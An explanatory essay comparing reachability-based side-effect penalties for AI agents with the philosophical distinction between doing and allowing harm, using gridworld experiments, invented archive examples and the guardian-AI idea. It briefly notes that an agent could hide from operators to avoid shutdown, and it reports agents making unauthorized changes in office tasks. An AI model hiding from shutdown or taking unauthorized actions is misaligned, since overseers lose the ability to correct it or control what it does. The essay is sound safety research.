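# Reachability-based side-effect penalties and the distinction between doing and allowing harm

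## What is a side-effect penalty, and what is the difference between doing and allowing harm?

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when it changes its surroundings, to discourage changes its task doesn't require. One family of these penalties measures change by reachability, which is how reliably and quickly the agent could bring about a given state of the world from the present one. In the versions relevant here, the agent is penalized for making states unreachable that would have remained reachable if it had done nothing. It is not penalized for losses that would have happened anyway, even if it could have prevented them. Moral philosophers debate a similar asymmetry, that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The similarity matters most for an AI whose job is to stop catastrophes caused by other people, because such an AI fails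 at its job whenever it allows one it could have stopped.

### The side-effects problem

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, a number that designers use to express the task. At each time step the agent receives the state, the condition of its environment at that moment, and chooses an action. The environment then passes into a new state, and the agent receives a reward. If a robot is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room, it loses no reward by breaking a vase in its way. If a program is rewarded only for eliminating a computer virus, it loses no reward by deleting the user's files. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give both examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They add that listing every possible disruption by hand takes a great deal of work and is unlikely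 to scale to complex environments.

Two more of their examples show that a general remedy must prevent some irreversible effects and allow others. In one, the agent must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. It will walk through the vase, because going around takes longer and the agent's reward doesn't depend on the vase. In the other, the agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but the designers want the agent to break the eggs and not the vase. A ban on all irreversible acts would save the vase, but it would also rule out the omelette, however large the reward for making it.

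Krakovna and colleagues therefore put a price on disruption instead of forbidding it:

total reward = task reward − β × penalty

The penalty weight β sets how heavily penalties count against task reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that walking through the vase earns 1 point more than going round it, an omelette earns 50 points, and breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each carry a penalty of 1, which is multiplied by β. With β at 10, smashing the vase gains 1 point and loses 10, so the agent goes round it, but it still makes the omelette for a net gain of 40. With β at 0.5, the agent smashes the vase for a net gain of half a point. With β at 60, it never makes the omelette. In this example, any weight between 1 and 50 gives the behaviour the designers want.

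The penalty applies in the same way to intended effects and side effects. The agent is penalized for breaking the eggs just as it is for breaking the vase, and it makes the omelette only because the reward for the task outweighs the penalty. A large enough reward would therefore also outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

To compute a penalty, designers compare the actual state of the world with a baseline. Several baselines are possible, and the ones that invite comparison with morality use a null action, which counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as the agent being turned off for that step. Suppose a cat knocks a vase off a shelf while the agent stands close enough to catch it. The vase would also have broken with the agent switched off, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it fall. If the agent's own arm knocks the vase off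 the shelf, the vase is still whole in the baseline, and the agent is penalized for the difference.

### Killing and letting die

People draw a similar line when they judge one another. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, an overview of the philosophical debate, gives the usual form of the principle, which is that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, illustrates it with two rescues. In the first, a party in a jeep is racing to save five people from the incoming tide and passes a single man in some other danger, because the five would die if the party stopped for him. In the second, the single man is stuck on the narrow road ahead. He is in no danger unless the jeep drives over him, but the party cannot reach the five in time any other way. In both cases, the choice is between one death and five. Foot takes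 it as clear that the party may leave the first man to die but may not run over the second.

Consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes determine what people ought to do, think that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, if they are right, there should be no moral objection to active euthanasia wherever passive euthanasia is permissible, and there should be an outcry at the failure to prevent millions of children from dying of malnutrition, dehydration and measles.

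The best-known attack on the distinction came out of the euthanasia debate. In 1973 the American Medical Association endorsed a policy that allowed doctors to stop treatment in some cases but never to kill a patient out of mercy. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, responded with two cases that differ in only one respect. Smith, who stands to inherit if his six-year-old cousin dies, drowns the boy in his bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom he sees his cousin slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, but the boy drowns without his intervention. Rachels thinks Jones obviously behaved no better than Smith. If letting die were in itself less bad than killing, Jones could offer "I only let him die" as at least a partial defence, but Rachels thinks it is no defence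 at all. He concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference. He argues that most real killings seem worse than most real cases of letting die because of other factors, such as the killer's motive.

Some critics dispute the comparison itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scott Hill objects that the two men face different choices, since Jones can kill the boy or let him die, while Smith doesn't have the option of merely letting him die. Hill imagines a third man who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him anyway, and judges this man worse than either of the others. Frances Kamm thinks even the original two cases differ, because if killing the culprit would somehow bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan accepts the verdict on the two cases for the sake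 of argument but questions what Rachels infers from it. Rachels assumes that a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference everywhere, as though each feature of an act added a fixed amount to a total, and Kagan sees no reason why moral factors should combine by addition.

*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Warren Quinn, 1989) gives the reply that matters most for a comparison with penalties. It defends the thesis that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. Quinn reads that thesis as a claim about what it takes to justify an act, which leaves open how blameworthy an unjustified act is. He compares it to the privacy of the home. The police can enter a house without permission for a weaker reason than an ordinary citizen can, so the right against police entry is easier to override. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by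 a private citizen, because blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so both fail any standard, high or low. Their equal wickedness is therefore no evidence that killing and letting die have the same standard of justification.

Quinn's reading also makes it fair to compare the distinction with a side-effect penalty. The penalty sets how much task reward must be at stake before the agent will cause a given loss. This is a crude version of a standard of justification, and it assigns no blame. The jeep party faces a similar question because it must weigh five lives against any harm it does or allows on the way, whereas Smith and Jones have only an inheritance to weigh.

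### Four relations to a harmful sequence

The examples so far rely on the reader's sense of which cases count as doing harm. Foot tries to explain what makes them so. On her view, a harm comes about through a sequence of events, and what matters is the agent's relation to that sequence. She distinguishes four relations, which a house fire can illustrate. Someone who sets the fire initiates the sequence. Someone who throws petrol on a fire that was about to go out sustains it. Someone who takes down a fireproof barrier that was keeping the flames from the next house enables the fire to spread. Someone who could put the fire out but walks past forbears to prevent the damage.

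Foot counts initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, gives an example of each kind of allowing. A person forbears to prevent when he leaves a leaking tap to run, and enables when he pulls out a plug and lets the water flow. Sustaining counts as doing even though the sequence is already under way. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* quotes a later footnote in which Foot explains that a person who keeps a sequence going past its natural end initiates a new stage of it. Enabling causes her critics the most trouble, because it requires the agent to remove something, and some removals look very much like killing.

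This distinction is easily confused with two others, one of which is between what a person intends and what she merely foresees. The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers use in the abortion debate, holds that it is sometimes permissible to bring about a foreseen result that it would be wrong to aim at. Foot once found the arguments for the doctrine conclusive, but came to think that its appeal came from the distinction between doing and allowing. A person can do harm without intending it. The driver of a runaway tram who steers away from five workmen and onto a track with one man on it kills that man without aiming at his death. A person can also intend a harm that she only allows, as when she deliberately leaves a relative to die because she wants him dead. A penalty that compares states of the world doesn't depend on intention, so an agent that breaks a vase receives the same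 penalty whether it meant to break the vase or merely took the shortest path.

Doing is also easily confused with moving. Most doings involve movement and most allowings do not, but Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects more cases, several of them from Jonathan Bennett. In one, a man finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates her by keeping still, which most people would call killing. In another, a benefactor rings her attorney to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child, and she arguably lets the child die even though she did something to bring the death about. Philosophers disagree about how to classify some of these cases, but they are still a problem for a side-effect penalty. The null action describes what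 would happen with the agent switched off, which is much closer to keeping still than to any of Foot's four relations. If a robot came to rest on someone's chest and then took the null action, the result would exactly match the world the penalty compares it with for that step.

The distinction is also compatible with the view that allowing harm can be a grave wrong, as when someone has a duty to protect the victim. Foot observes that a man can murder his child by letting it starve as well as by poisoning it, and that the law will convict him either way. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she says that leaving the boy in the bathtub to drown is as bad as drowning him, because charity and the special duty of care owed to children both require rescuing him.

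### Guardian AI

Some proposals would give an AI such a duty. A guardian AI is an AI whose job is to prevent catastrophes that others would cause. A modest one could watch over a single laboratory and lock its doors when needed. The most ambitious version is the "AI Nanny", which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) as a temporary protector for the whole species. He argued that advancing technology lets people do ever greater damage with ever less money and skill, and that nobody can halt the advance or police it well. He proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its goals would include preventing the development of technologies that threatened its mission, and handing over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he called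 somewhat arbitrary. In the meantime, people could work out how to bring about a good Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines far more intelligent than humans transform the world.

Goertzel thinks building such a system safely is much easier than building an AI that keeps friendly goals while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent. But according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggest that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.

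Any guardian also needs a limit on what it may do to people while protecting them. Goertzel's sketch includes a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. A reachability-based penalty would instead limit the guardian based on which states of the world it makes unreachable, without consulting human opinion. Does this penalty match the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm, or only approximate it in simple cases? And should an AI whose whole purpose is to prevent harm observe that distinction at all?

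## How does the penalty charge for what the agent destroys and not for what it fails to save?

The asymmetry comes from the choice of baseline and the choice of how to count differences from it, which Krakovna and colleagues treat separately. If the baseline is a world where the agent did nothing, a loss that would have happened anyway occurs in both worlds and adds nothing to the penalty. If designers count only the options the agent has closed off, and not the ones it has kept open, a rescue does not change the penalty. Changing either choice changes the penalty for a rescue or for standing by.

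### Reachability

Both choices use the same quantity, the reachability of a state y from a state x, written R(x; y). Krakovna and colleagues define it as follows:

R(x; y) = the highest value, over all policies, of E[γ^N]

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under that policy, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how fast reachability falls with distance. If γ is 0.99, a state the agent can reach with certainty has a reachability of 0.99 at one step away, 0.90 at ten steps, and 0.37 at a hundred. An unreachable state has a reachability of 0, and every state has a reachability of 1 from itself.

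If γ is exactly 1, distance doesn't matter, and the reachability of a state is the agent's highest possible probability of ever getting there. This undiscounted version penalizes only irreversible changes, while the discounted version also penalizes changes that the agent would need time to reverse.

Reachability depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it plans to do. If a robot carries matches, it can reach the state in which the library has burnt down, even if it would never light one. The definition also ignores whether a state is good or bad, so the state with the burnt library is treated like any other.

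### Three baselines

Suppose an agent starts work at 9 a.m., and at noon a fire it didn't start destroys a warehouse it could have saved. At 3 p.m., designers can calculate the penalty by comparing the actual world with one of three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was at 9 a.m., with the warehouse standing. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be at 3 p.m. if the agent had done nothing all day. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had behaved as it did until its last action, then done nothing instead of that action. The warehouse is gone in both inaction baselines, so only a comparison with the starting state penalizes the agent for the loss.

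The starting-state baseline also penalizes the agent for changes that nobody would blame on it, such as the movement of a clock's hands, an example Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They also point out that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the world comes to suit the real goals of the agent's designers. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. For the initial inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way would have put the world in order. For the stepwise baseline, it is that those processes, which include the people nearby, keep adjusting to whatever the agent does. A fire fits the last two assumptions badly because it is a process already under way that does not put the world in order.

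The choice between the two inaction baselines matters mostly for sequences of actions. The initial baseline penalizes the agent for a difference as long as the difference lasts, which can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, but designers must add a forecast, called an inaction rollout, to detect delayed effects.

Krakovna and several of the same colleagues later gave the reason for an inaction baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020). They accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but say that the agent does not cause these outcomes, so they are not its side effects. They describe their general aim as capturing the heuristic of "do no harm". The resemblance to the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm is therefore deliberate, at least for the baseline.

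### Counting the losses

Once designers have a baseline, they need a measure of how far the actual state departs from it. The simplest measure is unreachability, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. It fails because any irreversible act brings it to its maximum, so that breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replace it with relative reachability:

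penalty = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states. For each one, designers take its reachability from the baseline and subtract its reachability from the current state. A positive result means that the agent has made the state harder to reach, and it goes into the sum. A negative result means that the agent has made the state easier to reach, and the max replaces it with 0. The penalty is the average over all states. Krakovna and colleagues call this way of counting truncated difference. The alternative, absolute difference, drops the minus sign instead, so that gains in reachability count as impact just as losses do.

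### Two archives

Applying these formulas to an invented example shows what each choice contributes. A town has two archives, A and B, each either intact or burnt. Burning is permanent, and the agent can always burn an intact archive. The four possible states are both intact, only A burnt, only B burnt, and both burnt. Reachability is undiscounted.

If the agent burns A when nothing else threatens it, the baseline is "both intact", from which the agent could reach all four states. From "only A burnt" it can reach just that state and "both burnt". It has lost two of the four states, so the penalty is 0.5.

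Now suppose somebody else sets fire to A, and the fire will destroy it within one time step unless the agent puts it out. Both inaction baselines are then "only A burnt". If the agent lets the fire burn, the actual state matches the baseline and the penalty is 0. If it puts the fire out, it can reach every state it could have reached from the baseline, plus two more. The penalty is then still 0 under truncated difference, but 0.5 under absolute difference because of the two added states. With the starting-state baseline, "both intact", the penalty is 0.5 for letting A burn and 0 for saving it.

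| Penalty | Burning a safe archive | Letting another's fire burn it | Putting the fire out | Moral view it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline, truncated difference | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A duty not to destroy, and no duty to rescue |
| Inaction baseline, absolute difference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A duty to leave the course of events alone |
| Starting-state baseline, truncated difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Consequentialism, on which a loss counts the same whether done or allowed |

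The agent's choice depends on how its options differ in task reward and penalty. Suppose the penalty weight β is 10 and the penalty is applied once, at the end of the fire. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent would give up as much as 5 points of task reward to save the archive. Under the inaction baseline with absolute difference, it would save the archive only if doing so gained it more than 5 points. Under the inaction baseline with truncated difference, it receives no penalty either way, so it would let the archive burn if putting out the fire reduced its task reward by even a hundredth of a point.

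The usual form of relative reachability therefore distinguishes doing harm from allowing it more sharply than the moral principle it resembles. The principle only makes allowing harm easier to justify, while an agent that receives no penalty for allowing harm needs no justification for it.

The penalty for the rescue is zero only if the agent could still burn the archive later and reachability is not discounted. If the agent had no way to burn the archive, the rescue would make the state "only A burnt" unreachable, which would count as a loss. With discounting, the rescue incurs a small penalty because it moves the burnt states one step further away. At γ = 0.99, this penalty is about 0.005. The penalty for burning a safe archive is about 0.4975, roughly a hundred times as large, so the asymmetry remains.

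Krakovna and colleagues consider a similar case with two vases and get the same penalty of 1/2 for breaking one of them. If one vase is broken when the other would have been broken in the baseline, the penalty is 1/4. In the town, an agent would get this penalty for steering the fire from A to B. One archive burns either way, but truncated difference gives no credit for saving A that could cancel the penalty for losing B. Someone who thinks that turning a danger onto a new victim needs more justification than leaving it alone would expect a penalty of this kind.

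Relative reachability improves on unreachability by penalizing larger disasters more than smaller ones, but the same arithmetic makes the difference very small after the first few losses. Once one archive has burnt, burning the other makes only one more state unreachable and adds 0.25 to the penalty. In a town with a hundred archives, the penalty would be 0.5 for burning one, 0.75 for burning two, and just under 1 for burning all of them.

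### No credit above the default

The 2020 paper gives another explanation of why the agent gets no credit for a rescue. Krakovna and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for every task the agent could still complete in future, where each task is to reach one state. They cap the bonus at what the agent could have achieved from the inaction baseline. If the agent needs n steps to reach a state from where it is, and would have needed m steps from the baseline, then in a deterministic world the bonus for that state is the smaller of γ^n and γ^m. The agent can't influence γ^m, so raising the bonus is equivalent to lowering the relative reachability penalty. Truncating the penalty therefore caps the agent's credit in the same way. The agent gets no extra bonus for keeping open a future in which the archive survives, even though that future is better than the default.

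Without the ceiling, the agent would have a reason to stop any event that narrows its options, including events that don't concern it. The paper calls this interference. By its definition, an interference incentive exists if some policy earns a larger bonus than the baseline policy when the task reward is zero. The paper proves that with the ceiling, no such policy exists in a deterministic world.

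By this definition, an agent interferes if it puts out somebody else's fire because its bonus or penalty favours doing so. Leaving the default course for any reason other than the agent's task counts as interference, however bad the default would have been. The same mathematical step therefore removes both the incentive to meddle and the incentive to rescue.

### Attainable utility

A rival penalty counts gains deliberately. Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, asks how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, each expressed as a reward function. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use for comparison, it is:

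penalty = the average, over the goals r, of |V_r(baseline) − V_r(current)|

V_r is the most reward the agent could collect if it pursued goal r from then on. Relative reachability measures the same thing for goals of the form "be in state s", and the review *Low impact agency* (2023) treats the two measures as cases of one general formula. The goals need not resemble anything the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated 30 at random by default, and found that five were enough to prevent most of the side effects in their small test worlds.

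Some penalties also count gains because an agent that becomes able to achieve more is harder to correct. If its operators were about to switch it off, hiding from them would preserve its options, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that proposed the method, argues more broadly that improving one's ability to achieve a wide range of goals is a gain in power and therefore an impact.

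In the archive example, this protection gives rescue and arson the same penalty, 0.5. The same pattern appears in Vase, a published test world where a vase on a conveyor belt will break at the end of the belt and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With an inaction baseline and undiscounted reachability, Krakovna and colleagues report that truncated difference gives no penalty for removing the vase, because the agent could put it back, while absolute difference always penalizes the removal. They warn that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing losses does.

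### The Sushi experiment

The best evidence about the baseline comes from Sushi, a test world in the same paper. Sushi is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt on the way. The designers want it to leave the dish alone.

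The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of every action in every state and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Each run had 9,000 episodes in which random exploration gradually fell to zero, then 1,000 with no exploration. For every penalty, the experimenters tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant interference.

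With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability scored 0 because the agent took the food off the belt. With either inaction baseline, it scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Attainable utility gave the same pattern, and the choice between truncated and absolute difference had little effect. Sushi is therefore evidence for the first source of the asymmetry, the baseline, but provides little evidence about truncation.

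The layout probably explains why the starting-state version failed at every weight. Both routes earn the same task reward, so even the smallest penalty for an eaten dish determines which one the agent takes. The layout would also explain the score of 0.8, since an agent without a penalty has no reason to prefer either route. The scores near 1 deserve some caution, because the experimenters chose each weight using a performance measure that was hidden from the agent and that designers wouldn't have for a new task. The score of 0 is stronger evidence, since none of the eight weights produced a better one.

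Turner and colleagues found the same effect in a world where a pallet moves towards a person. The agent blocked the pallet under the starting-state version of their penalty, but let it pass under the versions with inaction baselines and under relative reachability. Turner and colleagues scored blocking as a failure because they held that an agent should not impede workers.

In both worlds, the agent should not have interfered, because the event was a meal or a normal part of somebody's work. Neither experiment included an event that the designers would have wanted the agent to stop but did not reward it for stopping. If the sushi had been poisoned, an agent with an inaction baseline would still have received no penalty for letting the person eat it.

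### The record since 2019

These results come from worlds with few states, and exact relative reachability is hard to use anywhere else. It requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other, and a town with 20 archives has about a million states and a trillion pairs of them. Krakovna and colleagues also relied on a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing, and they say the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a larger test environment, based on Conway's Game of Life, in *SafeLife 1.0*, and judged that both penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

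*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the attainable utility penalty to SafeLife, whose worlds have billions of states, using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network had learned from random exploration. On the one task with continual random change, the penalized agent caused 61% fewer side effects than an unpenalized agent and earned 11% more reward. It caused only a quarter fewer on another task, and 37% fewer on a third, where it earned less reward. The agents were trained and tested in the same worlds. The side-effect score compared the final pattern of cells with the pattern that would have developed without the agent, so an agent could not lose points for failing to save a pattern that was going to die.

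Krakovna and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to approximate their bonus for future tasks. On Sushi, the approximate version interfered 0.05 times per episode when it used the inaction baseline and 0.64 times when it didn't, which supports the earlier finding about baselines. They also built a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, in which an agent can wedge boxes against walls and never get them out. The exact method ran out of memory on this puzzle, but the approximate one averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

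Later work has mostly borrowed parts of these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise inaction baseline with a penalty on negative changes only, so it keeps both sources of the asymmetry. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes a version of attainable utility in a theoretical design for an agent that accepts correction. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures as still limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. It attributes this mainly to the need for the agent to observe the state of the world, because advanced agents work in settings too open-ended for that.

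By 2026 researchers were testing related ideas on language models that use software tools, but without calculating reachability. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, build a penalty like attainable utility from several overseers' scores for each action, and report fewer violations in coding tasks and text games. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks each and found changes the user had not authorized in 15.2% of runs. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, cite relative reachability as a precedent for sorting 536 software tools into five classes by how far an agent could undo their effects. These classifications are draft judgments, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of his ratings matched.

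None of these three projects trains an agent on relative reachability, so they cannot show whether the original penalty would work at this scale. But they treat inaction the same way. In Overman and Bayati's formula, the penalty for the designated cautious action, which may be doing nothing, is always zero. The office benchmark counts only changes that a model makes, and the reversibility classes apply only to tools that an agent calls. Neither would count anything against an assistant that watched someone else delete a folder and could have stopped it.

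## Is "it would have happened anyway" a sound test of who did the harm?

The test is sound in ordinary cases. If a man drowns a swimmer by pushing her head under water, she would have lived without him. If he only fails to throw a rope to a swimmer who is already drowning, she would have drowned anyway. The test fails when somebody else would have done the same harm, because it then clears the person who did it. Likewise, a penalty with an inaction baseline doesn't penalize an AI agent for harm that would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Philosophers found most of the test's failures while arguing about how to define doing harm, before anyone built it into a reachability penalty.

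### Switched off, or never switched on

The philosopher Alan Donagan proposed the test that most closely matches the null action in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent allowed a harm if it would still have occurred had the agent left "the course of nature" alone, and did the harm otherwise. It is unclear what abstaining amounts to for a human being, and the entry suggests imagining the person asleep or in a trance. Abstaining is easier to define for a machine, because designers can imagine it switched off. The stepwise inaction baseline in effect applies Donagan's test to each action in turn.

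Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, instead compare a world where the AI is turned on with one where it never is. They imagine that the AI's start signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The designers compare the likely future if the signal gets through with the likely future if it doesn't. One version of the penalty uses billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of them. Differences in either direction count, so preventing a catastrophe would be treated as impact, just as causing one would.

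This baseline roughly corresponds to asking whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. But the machine still exists when the signal fails, and Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people would probably try to turn it on again. If people succeeded, the comparison world would soon contain the same AI doing much the same things, and even an enormous impact would look small. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that designers could stop the AI from taking these attempts into account, but they leave the details to other work.

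### Running the counterexamples

Shelly Kagan's counterexample to the never-existed test concerns two princes. The younger squanders his inheritance and begs food from his elder brother, who is now king. The king refuses, and the younger brother starves. Had the king never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test implies that the king killed him. But the king plainly only let him die. A penalty with the never-switched-on baseline would also wrongly penalize an AI in the king's position for the death. Neither inaction baseline would, because the brother would still have starved if the king had sat motionless.

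An AI is in the king's position whenever it holds a post that somebody else would otherwise have filled. Suppose a port replaces its traffic controller with an AI, and two ships collide because the AI sends no warning. The controller would have prevented the collision, so the never-switched-on baseline penalizes the AI, but the null-action baseline doesn't. The penalty seems more reasonable here than for the king, because the port gave up its other protection when it installed the AI.

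Asking what would have happened if the agent had been absent deals with the case of the king, but Frances Howard-Snyder has a counterexample to that test too. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the man in the same way at the same time. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, although he clearly killed the man, and Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness doesn't make what Franz did any less wrong. Donagan's version gives the same wrong answer, because Hans would also have stepped in if Franz had fallen into a trance. The penalty gives it too, because the victim is dead in the baseline whether designers imagine the agent idle for one step, idle from the start or never switched on, so the penalty for his death is 0. Likewise, in the two-archive town, an agent receives no penalty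 for burning an archive that somebody else's fire was about to destroy.

Howard-Snyder's other case targets Bennett's account of the distinction, but it also counts against Donagan's. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this, and knows he could turn his gun on Baxter instead, but he wants Victor dead. Bennett replied that the relevant fact is Victor's death at a particular moment, and that Victor would have died later if Sassan had not fired. Howard-Snyder then changed the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at exactly the same moment.

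The penalty also depends on timing. Suppose, in the two-archive town, that another person's fire will destroy archive A in two time steps, and that the agent burns A now. After one null action, A would still be standing and the agent could still put the fire out. The stepwise baseline without an inaction rollout therefore gives a penalty of 0.5, the same as for burning a safe archive. If the other fire would destroy A in one step, the penalty is 0. With the initial inaction baseline, the penalty in the two-step case is 0.5 for one step and then disappears, because A has burnt in the baseline too. An agent that acts just before another wrongdoer may therefore receive the full penalty or none, depending on how long its designers make each time step.

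Donagan's test errs in the opposite direction in a counterexample from Bennett. An alarm will sound if Henry presses a button, and Henry feels a spasm coming on that will jerk his hand onto the button unless he controls himself. He does, and the alarm stays silent. If he had been unable to exercise his agency, the alarm would have sounded, so on Donagan's test Henry counts as keeping it silent. Bennett thinks Henry merely refrains from setting it off.

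A robot could be in Henry's position if a spring pushed its arm onto the button whenever its motors lost power. By holding its arm up, it departs from the baseline, in which the alarm is ringing. Under truncated difference the penalty is still 0, as long as the robot could let the alarm ring later, so the misclassification doesn't affect the penalty. It would matter if the button set off a bomb, because the robot could then relax its arm, as it would if switched off, and get no penalty for the explosion.

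The table shows the penalty for each case under truncated difference. The never-switched-on column gives the penalty when designers combine that baseline with relative reachability.

| Case | Usual verdict | Baseline: never switched on | Baseline: switched off for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king refuses his brother food | Allows the death | Penalty | 0 |
| Franz tortures, with Hans in reserve | Does the harm | 0 | 0 |
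| Sassan shoots, and Baxter would have killed at the same moment | Does the harm | 0 | 0 |
| Sassan shoots, and Baxter would have been a step slower | Does the harm | Penalty for one step, then 0 | Penalty |
| Henry holds his hand still | Merely refrains | 0 | 0 |

Kagan considers one more refinement, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had been present but reacted differently. Someone watches Maude drown. She would have lived if he had saved her, so by this test he drowned her, and the distinction between doing and allowing disappears. A penalty that compared each action with the best alternative would have the same result. It would penalize Franz if he could have stopped Hans, but it would also penalize the agent for every rescue he failed to attempt.

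Bennett himself thinks that Donagan's test captures part of how people ordinarily judge. If a man has to strain against his own spasms to keep still, and his stillness kills somebody, Bennett expects people to say that he did the killing. The counterexamples show that the test cannot define doing harm, but it may still be a fair guide when nobody like Hans is waiting to cause the harm anyway.

### When many agents would do the same

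Frances Kamm defends roughly this position. She holds that the right baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where the harm is overdetermined (more than one cause was sufficient to bring it about).

Kamm was answering critics who think that the distinction between doing and allowing harm may be an effect of wording. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between two plans for dealing with a disease expected to kill 600. When the experimenters said that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When they said that 400 would die under the same plan, only 22% did. People seem to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and the wording can determine which of the two they see. Kamm's baseline stays the same however the case is described. An inaction baseline computed from a model of the world has the same advantage,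 since rewording the task doesn't change the forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

Camilla Colombo replies that this reassurance works only for people who already accept a particular account of the distinction. Her own account, in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction* (2018), is that an agent does harm when the outcome depends on her within a "self-contained" network of causes. Which networks count as self-contained depends partly on people's expectations about what normally happens and what ought to happen. She concludes that some cases have no settled answer. If she is right, using a penalty with a fixed baseline means stipulating who did the harm in such cases rather than discovering it.

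Kamm's exception would be small if overdetermined harms were rare. They may be rare among humans, since a person in Franz's position seldom has someone like Hans ready to do the harm if they refrain. But if many copies of an AI system work in the same setting with the same instructions, a copy that refrains may leave the opportunity to the next.

Suppose the agent burns an archive, and that if it had not, each of 50 other agents would have had an independent 5% chance of burning it in the same time step. The chance that at least one of them would have done so is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The archive would have survived in about 8% of the possible baselines, so the expected penalty falls from 0.5 to about 0.04. Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, but this probably lowers the penalty further, because if one copy has found a reason to burn the archive, the others may well have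 found it too.

The same calculation applies when several agents act together. If two agents set fire to the archive at once, and either fire would have been enough to destroy it, each agent's baseline already includes the other's fire, so both get a penalty of 0.

How often this would happen outside an invented town is an open question. The Sushi and Vase test worlds each contain a single learning agent, so good results there don't show how a group of them would behave. Kamm's exception is also hard to add to the current penalty, because the formula compares two states of the world, and a state in which the archive has burnt contains no information about who burnt it.

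### Responsibility for the default

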